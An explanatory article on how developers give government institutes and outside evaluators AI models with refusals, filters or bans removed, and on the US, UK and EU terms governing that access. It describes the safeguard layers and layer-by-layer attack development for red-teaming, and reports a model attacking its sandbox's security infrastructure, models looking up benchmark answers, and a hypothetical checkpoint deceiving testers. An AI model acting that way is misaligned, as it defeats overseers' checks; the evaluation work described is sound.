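# Government and researcher access to AI models with safeguards removed

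## What safeguard-removed access is and who receives it

Safeguard-removed access is an arrangement in which an AI developer lets selected outside testers use a version of its model that answers harmful requests, or that runs without the public product's filters and enforcement. The testers work mainly for two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and for private or non-profit organisations that evaluate models for their developers. A few are academics or independent researchers. They want to find out how much a model could help someone planning, for example, a biological attack or a break-in to a computer network, and how well the developer's protections would stop that person. The public product is poorly suited to measuring the model's dangerous abilities because its protections are designed to block access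 to them.

### The layers around a deployed model

In *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), the London defence think tank RUSI distinguishes an AI model from the AI system that a developer builds with it. The model is the trained neural network and its weights (the numbers set by training). Safeguards are built into both the model and the system. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers all of them by defining safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

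Refusal training is the innermost layer of safeguards. After a model has learned from its main body of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Some requests still get through, so developers add protections outside the model.

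The next safeguard is a set of filters, usually called classifiers. A classifier is separate software, often itself a model, that checks what the user sends and what the main model produces. When a classifier blocks a request, another model may answer it. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

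The outermost layer of safeguards focuses on users more than on individual answers. Developers monitor accounts over time, look for patterns of abuse after the fact and ban offenders. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

A developer can remove these layers separately, and two companies have described doing so. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the British institute from May 2025 for work on biological misuse. OpenAI provided helpful-only variants, which lack the trained refusals. It also switched off selected filters so that the testers could probe one component at a time, and disabled account bans so that they could fail as often as they needed to. In addition, it shared prototypes of new safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models.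 These items helped the testers choose what to target but did not remove any safeguards.

Anthropic's account is similar. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company says it gave both government institutes models ranging "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards", along with the live scores that its classifiers assigned to each attempt. UK AISI has confirmed less. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges "in-depth model access" from both companies, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. The layer-by-layer description therefore relies on the developers' accounts, though the institute endorsed it and had the opportunity to object.

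### Helpful-only models, unfiltered models and early checkpoints

"Safeguards removed" can describe quite different objects.

A helpful-only model is one that will answer any request, including a harmful one. Not all developers define it the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company creates such models through post-training, the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a version that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards". Under OpenAI's description, developers train the model to comply, while under Anthropic's they may only need to leave out the training to refuse. In both cases the tester is working with a different version from the released model and has to assume that the two are about equally capable.

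Testing a normal model with its filters off avoids that assumption. The model has the same weights that the public will use, including its trained refusals, and lacks only the surrounding software. This setup is better for a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when left to choose, because helpful-only training could change the tendencies being studied. OpenAI used it to test whether a model given a very hard hacking exercise would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI adds that these figures do not describe normal use, where the safeguards would be running.

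An early checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Its safety training may be missing, partial or complete, depending on when it was saved. Testers often receive checkpoints simply because the final model does not exist yet. OpenAI has supplied them to outside organisations since GPT‑4.

A checkpoint can also differ from the final product in ability. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic later released, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under its former name, UK AISI had already considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are available earlier, and said that how similar a proxy must be to the final model was an open scientific question.

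| Version | Trained refusals | Input and output filters | Monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | Present | On | On |
| Normal model, filters off | Present | Some or all off | By arrangement |
| Helpful-only model | Absent | By arrangement | By arrangement |
| Early checkpoint | Depends on the stage of training | By arrangement | By arrangement |

A statement that an institute "tested the model before release" doesn't specify whether the model had its safeguards in place. Anthropic writes that its external evaluators may test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

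### Why testers ask for these versions

Suppose a tester asks a production model how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and the model declines. The refusal shows how the model responds to the request, but not whether it has the knowledge to answer. In a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when it attempts a task, the refusal looks the same as a lack of knowledge and lowers the score.

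UK AISI asked developers for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. It argued that evaluators must draw out a model's full abilities to judge both the risk and whether the protections are adequate to it. A dangerous ability that customers can't reach is harmless only while the protections hold, and testers are there partly to find out whether they do.

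Filters can mislead evaluators in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for the pair, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Anthropic explains in the card that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected the cybersecurity tasks and passed them to the older model. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would have measured Opus 4.8 instead and underestimated the new model's cybersecurity skills.

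Testers can also find weaknesses in the defences more easily by working through one layer at a time. Anthropic describes testers who first develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger protections. It adds that helpful-only versions made it possible to score harmful outputs precisely. The work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The faults included product settings that let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation.

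Such tests cannot directly measure how well an ordinary attacker would do. OpenAI points out that UK AISI had tools, information and freedom from bans that no real attacker would have. Towards the end of the project, an attack that worked against the whole moderation system required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many flags, which would probably have got a public user banned. OpenAI has an interest in making this point, but it is a fair one, and it explains why UK AISI asked for the protected version as well as the unprotected one.

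### Removing safeguards does not open the model

Access also varies in how much of the model's internals a tester can see. The standard terms are black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each term covers.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, some of its internal activity, or the responses of its filters. It also lets the tester fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internal activity, its gradients (which show how each weight affects the result), and the filters themselves, and lets them fine-tune the model towards any objective.

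Charnock and colleagues classify helpful-only models as black-box access, along with early checkpoints, the model's raw reasoning and the ability to switch filters off. The tester types a question and gets a less guarded answer than a customer would, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under the same list, the classifier scores that Anthropic shared and the fine-tuning that UK AISI requested count as grey-box access. A tester could also have grey-box access to a model with every safeguard running.

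The scale is a poor measure of danger, however, because it ranks access by depth, and depth mostly tracks the risk that someone will reconstruct the developer's trade secrets or even the weights. Charnock and colleagues credit black-box access with "strong security guarantees", but the malicious evaluator in their own example uses a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, which requires no access to the model's internals.

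They also distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to test it. Apollo Research, an evaluator in London, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Access to a helpful-only model does not make up for a lack of time. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only the obvious vulnerabilities.

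### The recipients and how the arrangements began

Britain's AI Safety Institute came first. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023. That month, the UK government also held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government called the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026).

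Its American counterpart was created as a result of an executive order President Biden issued, also in 2023, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement said the institute would receive access to major new models but did not mention safeguards.

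Both bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one became CAISI in June 2025, as the auditing firm BABL AI noted in an update to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is unusually plain for an official source, stating that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not specify how many of them used such models.

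British access depends on voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Outside evaluators get versions with safeguards removed more selectively. By default, OpenAI gives them models intended for the public, and it provides helpful-only versions under stricter security when an evaluation requires them. For GPT‑5, organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety worked both with and without the safety mitigations, while several others received the model's reasoning instead. OpenAI has also given a panel of individual specialists access to a helpful-only model. They tested it on their own biological scenarios and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a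 novice.

### Customers with fewer restrictions

Developers also run programmes that relax safeguards for paying customers, which are easy to mistake for testing access. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model, but Mythos has relaxed safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a comparable programme for defensive security work, Daybreak Blue. UK AISI classes this kind of selective access as itself a safeguard, because it keeps the less restricted system away from everyone else.

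The customers in these programmes use the models for their own work. Mozilla, for example, uses successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser, and nobody expects it to assess Anthropic.

Customers also receive a more restrained model than the one testers can get. Anthropic's 5.1 system card first describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", but later states that it "has no safeguards". The first description fits Anthropic's test results better, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. Anthropic used a separate, helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 for its test of automated influence campaigns.

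## Government agreements, orders and codes

In the United States and Britain, government testers receive a model without its safeguards only if the developer agrees to supply one. Under the European Union's code of practice, which is backed by legislation, developers are expected to give testers such models, but these testers are mostly the developers' own staff and outside organisations that the developers appoint.

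Five terms largely determine how much a tester can do under any of these arrangements: who may test, which version of the model they receive, how long they have it, what they must keep secret and whether the developer may decline. The European terms are public, but several of the American and British terms are not. The US government is defending a lawsuit over its terms.

### The American agreements

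The US institute's August 2024 agreements were separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with each company on research into measuring capabilities and risks and reducing the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST did not mention how long the tests would last or any rule on confidentiality.

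The agreements have been fairly durable for voluntary ones. NIST presented them as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order and on promises developers had made to his administration. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on the day he returned to office, but the partnerships continued. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

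CAISI narrowed the gap in coverage by signing three new agreements in May 2026. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST announced the renegotiation but did not list the changed terms.

NIST said that CAISI had evaluated some models that were still unreleased. Staff from other parts of government may take part in evaluations, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that regularly gives feedback on the work. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons or network intrusion.

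NIST says that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. This statement describes a common practice and does not indicate that CAISI is entitled to such models. "Reduced" could mean anything from a model with almost no safeguards to a production model with one filter switched off. Because "frequently" does not mean always, CAISI may also have run some evaluations on the same safeguarded product that the public uses.

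Within weeks, there were reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded by asking two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and evaluators. He pointed to CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Those are a special case, though, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement.

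By November 2026 the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In October it had still worked with two security agencies on a public list of practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The list is guidance for organisations that train or test agents and does not replace reports on particular models. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

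### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order's third section, published in the Federal Register as part of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for examining new models before their release.

The procedure begins with a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must jointly develop it and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it after consulting CISA and White House officials. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes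 the threshold as classified too. Developers and researchers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate".

A developer with a model in training can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The trusted partners use the model mainly to protect critical infrastructure, so they resemble the approved customers for Anthropic's Mythos more than they resemble evaluators.

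The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government would see the model before them and well before the public. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer that offered the government only one week would still comply with the order. The full period contains about 21 working days, close to the 20 business days that the European code treats as adequate for most evaluations. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

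Section 3 also does not specify whether the government gets a model with or without its safeguards. Developers may provide "access to covered frontier models", with no mention of safeguards. Filters could hide the ability that makes a model covered, as they did with Fable 5. Unless the framework drawn up under the order addresses this, the agencies depend on what CAISI has negotiated.

CAISI has no named role in the procedure. Its parent agency, NIST, takes part only as a channel for consulting the commerce secretary. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so an evaluation of how much a model could help with a biological weapon would have to be done under CAISI's agreements or some other arrangement.

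The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These mainly protect the developer and its model. Section 3 does not require the test results to be published or the developer to act on them.

A developer may decline to take part. The order bars using section 3 to require a licence or pre-approval for AI models, so it seems a developer could also take part and then release a model over the government's objections. The Brennan Center notes that nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days ended before the tests were finished or while the two sides still disagreed.

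A company that declined to let the government test its models could still face pressure through powers outside the order. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Neither dispute began with a refusal to let the government test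 a model.

The administration has since kept to voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the end of September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological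 or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

### The unpublished framework

The details missing from the order should be in the "voluntary framework" that section 3 required the agencies to design within 60 days. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had met the deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official answered that the government did not have to "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified.

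Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the likeliest participants, commented on a draft of the framework, whose terms outside researchers cannot read. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that the companies argued for developers' freedom to continue A/B testing (comparing variants of a model with different groups of users) during development without government interference. The White House accepted this. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

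Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, explaining which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House in September to release the text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

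The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. That would exceed the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework stays within the order.

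On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, claiming that every page was exempt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the index that came with the government's letter.

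According to the index, the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". A second seven-page record is a draict executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are emails, plus one letter, that told AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The earliest is dated 25 June, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework, presumably under some interim understanding. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists, which fits the view of trusted partners as customers rather than testers.

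The government relies on three exemptions for the framework itself, one of which covers national security. In American law that exemption protects only properly classified material, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document later, or classified parts of it. Bot Mutiny reviewed documents in early November and found no court ruling on the exemption claims in them. The framework was still secret then.

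### The dispute over classification

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, objects that under the order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outside party with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. It also objects that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether a given company is eligible.

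The criticism seems right in substance, although the order spreads the work a little more widely than it implies. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, and the director has to consult other officials before deciding. But all of them belong to the executive branch, and one agency makes the final decision under a threshold that the public cannot see.

The federation's proposed remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, assess the standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Cleared agencies would still make the final decisions. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform.

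This would bring in expertise and provide independence from the developers. It would provide less independence from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, and the centres already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Campus Technology observes that detailed benchmarks of offensive hacking could help attackers measure and improve their own tools. Publication can also ruin a test. When NIST examined records of AI agents attempting hacking exercises, it found that some models had looked up walkthroughs and answers on the internet, so a high score partly measured their skill at searching. A Semafor columnist adds that the government gains a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, and would want to keep that strategic advantage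 private anyway.

This all applies to the questions, the answers and perhaps the scores of particular models, but it applies much less to the length of a test, the kind of access a developer provides, the rules on publication or the criteria for choosing partners. The government could release those and keep the exercises classified, roughly as the senators proposed with their annex. At present, a customer who hears that the government has tested a model cannot find out which tests it took or what counted as passing. A small developer may not know whether the framework applies to it.

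Security concerns justify limiting who holds the models more than they justify keeping the rules secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Access to a model with its safeguards removed would presumably be among the more attractive targets.

### Britain's voluntary arrangements

Britain has no counterpart to the order. UK AISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with individual developers, and the terms of its access are not public. The government has published 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are broad, non-binding statements of cooperation, mostly about public services and the economy. They mention the institute's work but do not specify which models it will receive, in what state or how early.

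The institute's published requests and the accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic show what the institute asked for and what it received on certain occasions, but not what any developer has agreed to provide in the future.

The institute had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that it also has no guaranteed minimum access time, or at least none long enough to meet the European guide. It has been more open about its confidentiality policy. When it set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only a selection of results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material.

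A developer may decline, because the British institute is not a regulator. The institute lost early access in September 2026, and Britain has been debating whether to legislate. Money is evidently a smaller problem for the institute than legal authority, since its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year allocated to CAISI, according to the Associated Press.

### The European code

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test their own models for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on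 safety and security, which contains the rules on testing, and Meta refused to sign.

Appendix 3.4 of that chapter covers internal and external evaluators and what the developer should give them. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Suitable evidence includes a doctorate or equivalent research experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field.

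The developer should then provide adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to its internal activity, gradients and written reasoning, and to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. A developer that has never made a helpful-only version does not have to make one for its evaluators, and can offer the existing version with the fewest mitigations. Even so, no published American or British agreement contains a comparable commitment.

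Evaluators should also receive technical information about the model, enough computing power and engineering support, including help finding software faults and refusals that would distort the results. For most risks and methods, the appendix treats at least 20 business days as a sign that evaluators have enough time to design the evaluation, correct its faults, run it and analyse the results. This figure is a guide, and a developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test.

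Appendix 3.5 adds a requirement that the developer have qualified independent evaluators examine the model, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The developer selects them and settles the details in private contracts.

The requirement has two exemptions. First, a developer does not need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed. To qualify, it must, among other things, understand the earlier model well enough to compare the two, find no materially higher scores on relevant benchmarks and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. Developers could use this exemption often, because they make the comparison themselves and many releases are modest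 updates of earlier models. The second exemption applies when a developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but found no qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 3.5, a separate rule in the same chapter, covers research after a model's release. Developers should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest mitigations. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Developers should publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing and disclosure. Academic researchers gain more from this measure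 than from either appendix because it covers selection and publication as well as access.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access for the evaluation through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can do so solely for denying access for an evaluation.

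These powers enforce the Act, and following the code is only one way to comply with it. A signatory that gave its evaluators ten days would not automatically break the law, but it would weaken its best evidence of compliance. CAISI and UK AISI try to test every important model before release, but the Commission does not. Its right to investigate is stronger than any power the American or British testers have, but the Act does not specify that the Commission must receive a helpful-only model.

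### The terms side by side

In this comparison, "not public" marks a term that may exist but that the parties have not disclosed.

| Term | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered; the division of testing work is not public | UK AISI | The developer's own team and qualified outside evaluators it appoints; the Commission or its experts in an investigation |
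| Versions supplied | CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards; any entitlement to them is not public. The order does not specify a version | Helpful-only and unfiltered models in projects that developers have described; the general terms are not public | Where appropriate, existing versions with the fewest mitigations, including a helpful-only version if there is one |
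| Time | CAISI's terms are not public. Up to 30 days under the order, before release to trusted partners | Not public | At least 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations |
| Secrecy | Classified benchmark; confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions whose details are not public | Methods confidential and results published selectively; terms with developers are not public | Evaluators protect commercial secrets; for research after release, developers may not normally delay findings beyond 30 business days |
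| May the developer decline? | Yes, in law | Yes | It may decline to sign the code, but must still comply with the Act, and risks a fine if it denies the Commission access |

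## Contracts and terms for outside evaluators and academics

Outside Europe, no law or public agreement entitles private evaluators or academics to a model without its safeguards. Developers decide who gets access and on what terms, and they keep most of their contracts private. In November 2025, however, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators alongside its post about external testing. These excerpts are probably the best public evidence of what evaluators sign.

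### The clauses that OpenAI published

The excerpts, which OpenAI describes as "illustrative", are a clause on research publications, a definition of confidential information and a list of exceptions to confidentiality. The first two use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator, while the exceptions refer to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", so the excerpts may come from different agreements and no single evaluator has necessarily signed all of them.

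The publication clause lets evaluators use their own work for research, academic publication and teaching, but not commercially, so an evaluator that sells security advice could not rework its findings for other clients. Evaluators need advance written permission to disclose OpenAI's confidential information. They must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not limit its reasons for refusing.

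The definition that matters most for safeguard-removed access is in the same clause, which makes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" confidential information. These are models that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so a model can be secret during the test but public by the time the report is ready. Different versions and snapshots (checkpoints) count separately.

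The outputs of a non-public model are also confidential, as is anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using one. If such a model writes a working exploit during a test, the evaluator must keep the exploit and the test score secret, and presumably also anything it writes about what the score means.

The confidentiality clause is broader still, covering all of the evaluator's work product, whichever model the evaluator used, and anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology. Evaluators may use this material only to perform services for OpenAI, except as the publication clause allows. The clause does not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it receives from someone entitled to share it.

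The terms of the agreement are confidential. Taken literally, this would stop an evaluator from telling readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI evidently permits some disclosure, because METR prints a note about the approval above its reports. OpenAI was stricter before GPT‑4 came out, when it gave a handful of safety researchers early access under an agreement that barred them from mentioning the programme at all, according to a participant whom it has since released from that duty.

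The list of exceptions is more favorable to the evaluator. The evaluator must keep information confidential for two years after its disclosure, and trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. If this wording applied to what METR learned about GPT‑5 in the summer of 2025, METR could speak freely in the summer of 2027, long after OpenAI had moved on to other models. It is also unclear when the two years would begin for a finding that evaluators make themselves, since OpenAI never disclosed it to them.

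A trade secret is, roughly, information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret. A training method would easily qualify. A finding that a model can help a novice grow a virus seems less likely to qualify, although OpenAI could argue that the transcripts supporting it reveal how the company trained the model.

Another exception allows published noncommercial research to include information that OpenAI has approved in writing or that results from a generally available version of its technology. Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The exceptions do not include voluntary warnings to a government agency, though whistleblower protection laws might cover them.

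### Three findings under these clauses

Three hypothetical findings show how the clauses would work. The results are based only on the excerpts. Other terms in the full contracts may change them, and OpenAI or a court could interpret the same words differently.

Suppose an evaluator tests the final version of a model a month before its launch and finds that it gives novices useful help with a dangerous laboratory technique. OpenAI then releases that same version. By the proposed publication date the model is public, which removes one reason for secrecy. But the evaluator still needs written approval under the publication clause, and its findings are still confidential work product under the confidentiality clause. An evaluator whose contract contains the exceptions could probably publish without asking, though OpenAI might object that the version was not generally available when it was tested.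 The evaluator could answer that objection by repeating the test on the public product, but for dangerous capabilities the product's safeguards would probably distort the result.

Now suppose the finding concerns a checkpoint that OpenAI never released, perhaps one that deceived its testers more often than the final model did. That checkpoint remains non-public even if OpenAI releases later versions. The evaluator needs permission to disclose confidential information and approval of the text. With the exceptions, it could publish after two years unless the finding revealed a trade secret. Without them, nothing in the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality. Nobody outside OpenAI could discover the same thing independently, because nobody else has the checkpoint.

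The last finding comes from a helpful-only version of a released model. It stays confidential after the launch because the definition of non-public models includes versions, and the public does not have this one. The exceptions also depend on which version OpenAI has made generally available, so they do not help until two years have passed. The clauses are therefore most restrictive about the results for which evaluators request special access. An evaluator with the exceptions in its contract could freely report that the public model refused a question about a pathogen, but it would need OpenAI's consent to add that the helpful-only version answered the question well.

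A normal model with its filters switched off is harder to classify. The publication clause concerns "models", and this one has the same weights as the public product, so it is arguably not a non-public model. But the exceptions apply to versions of "OpenAI Technology", which the excerpt doesn't define. That term could include the filters, and the public has never had a version without them. An evaluator's freedom to publish might depend on which term its contract uses.

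### How OpenAI has used its right of review

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and to check facts. Both reasons are sensible, since an evaluator that has had a model for three weeks can easily misdescribe it, and a careless report on a helpful-only model could contain instructions for a weapon. But the right of approval in the excerpts is broader than these reasons require, because OpenAI could also use it to block an accurate report that disclosed nothing sensitive.

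OpenAI described its practice in more detail in answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Evaluators who test the deployed model on their own may publish without approval, but they need approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what its system cards include about outside tests, though it shows evaluators its summaries beforehand. It also said it could, on request and where technically feasible, avoid keeping the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers.

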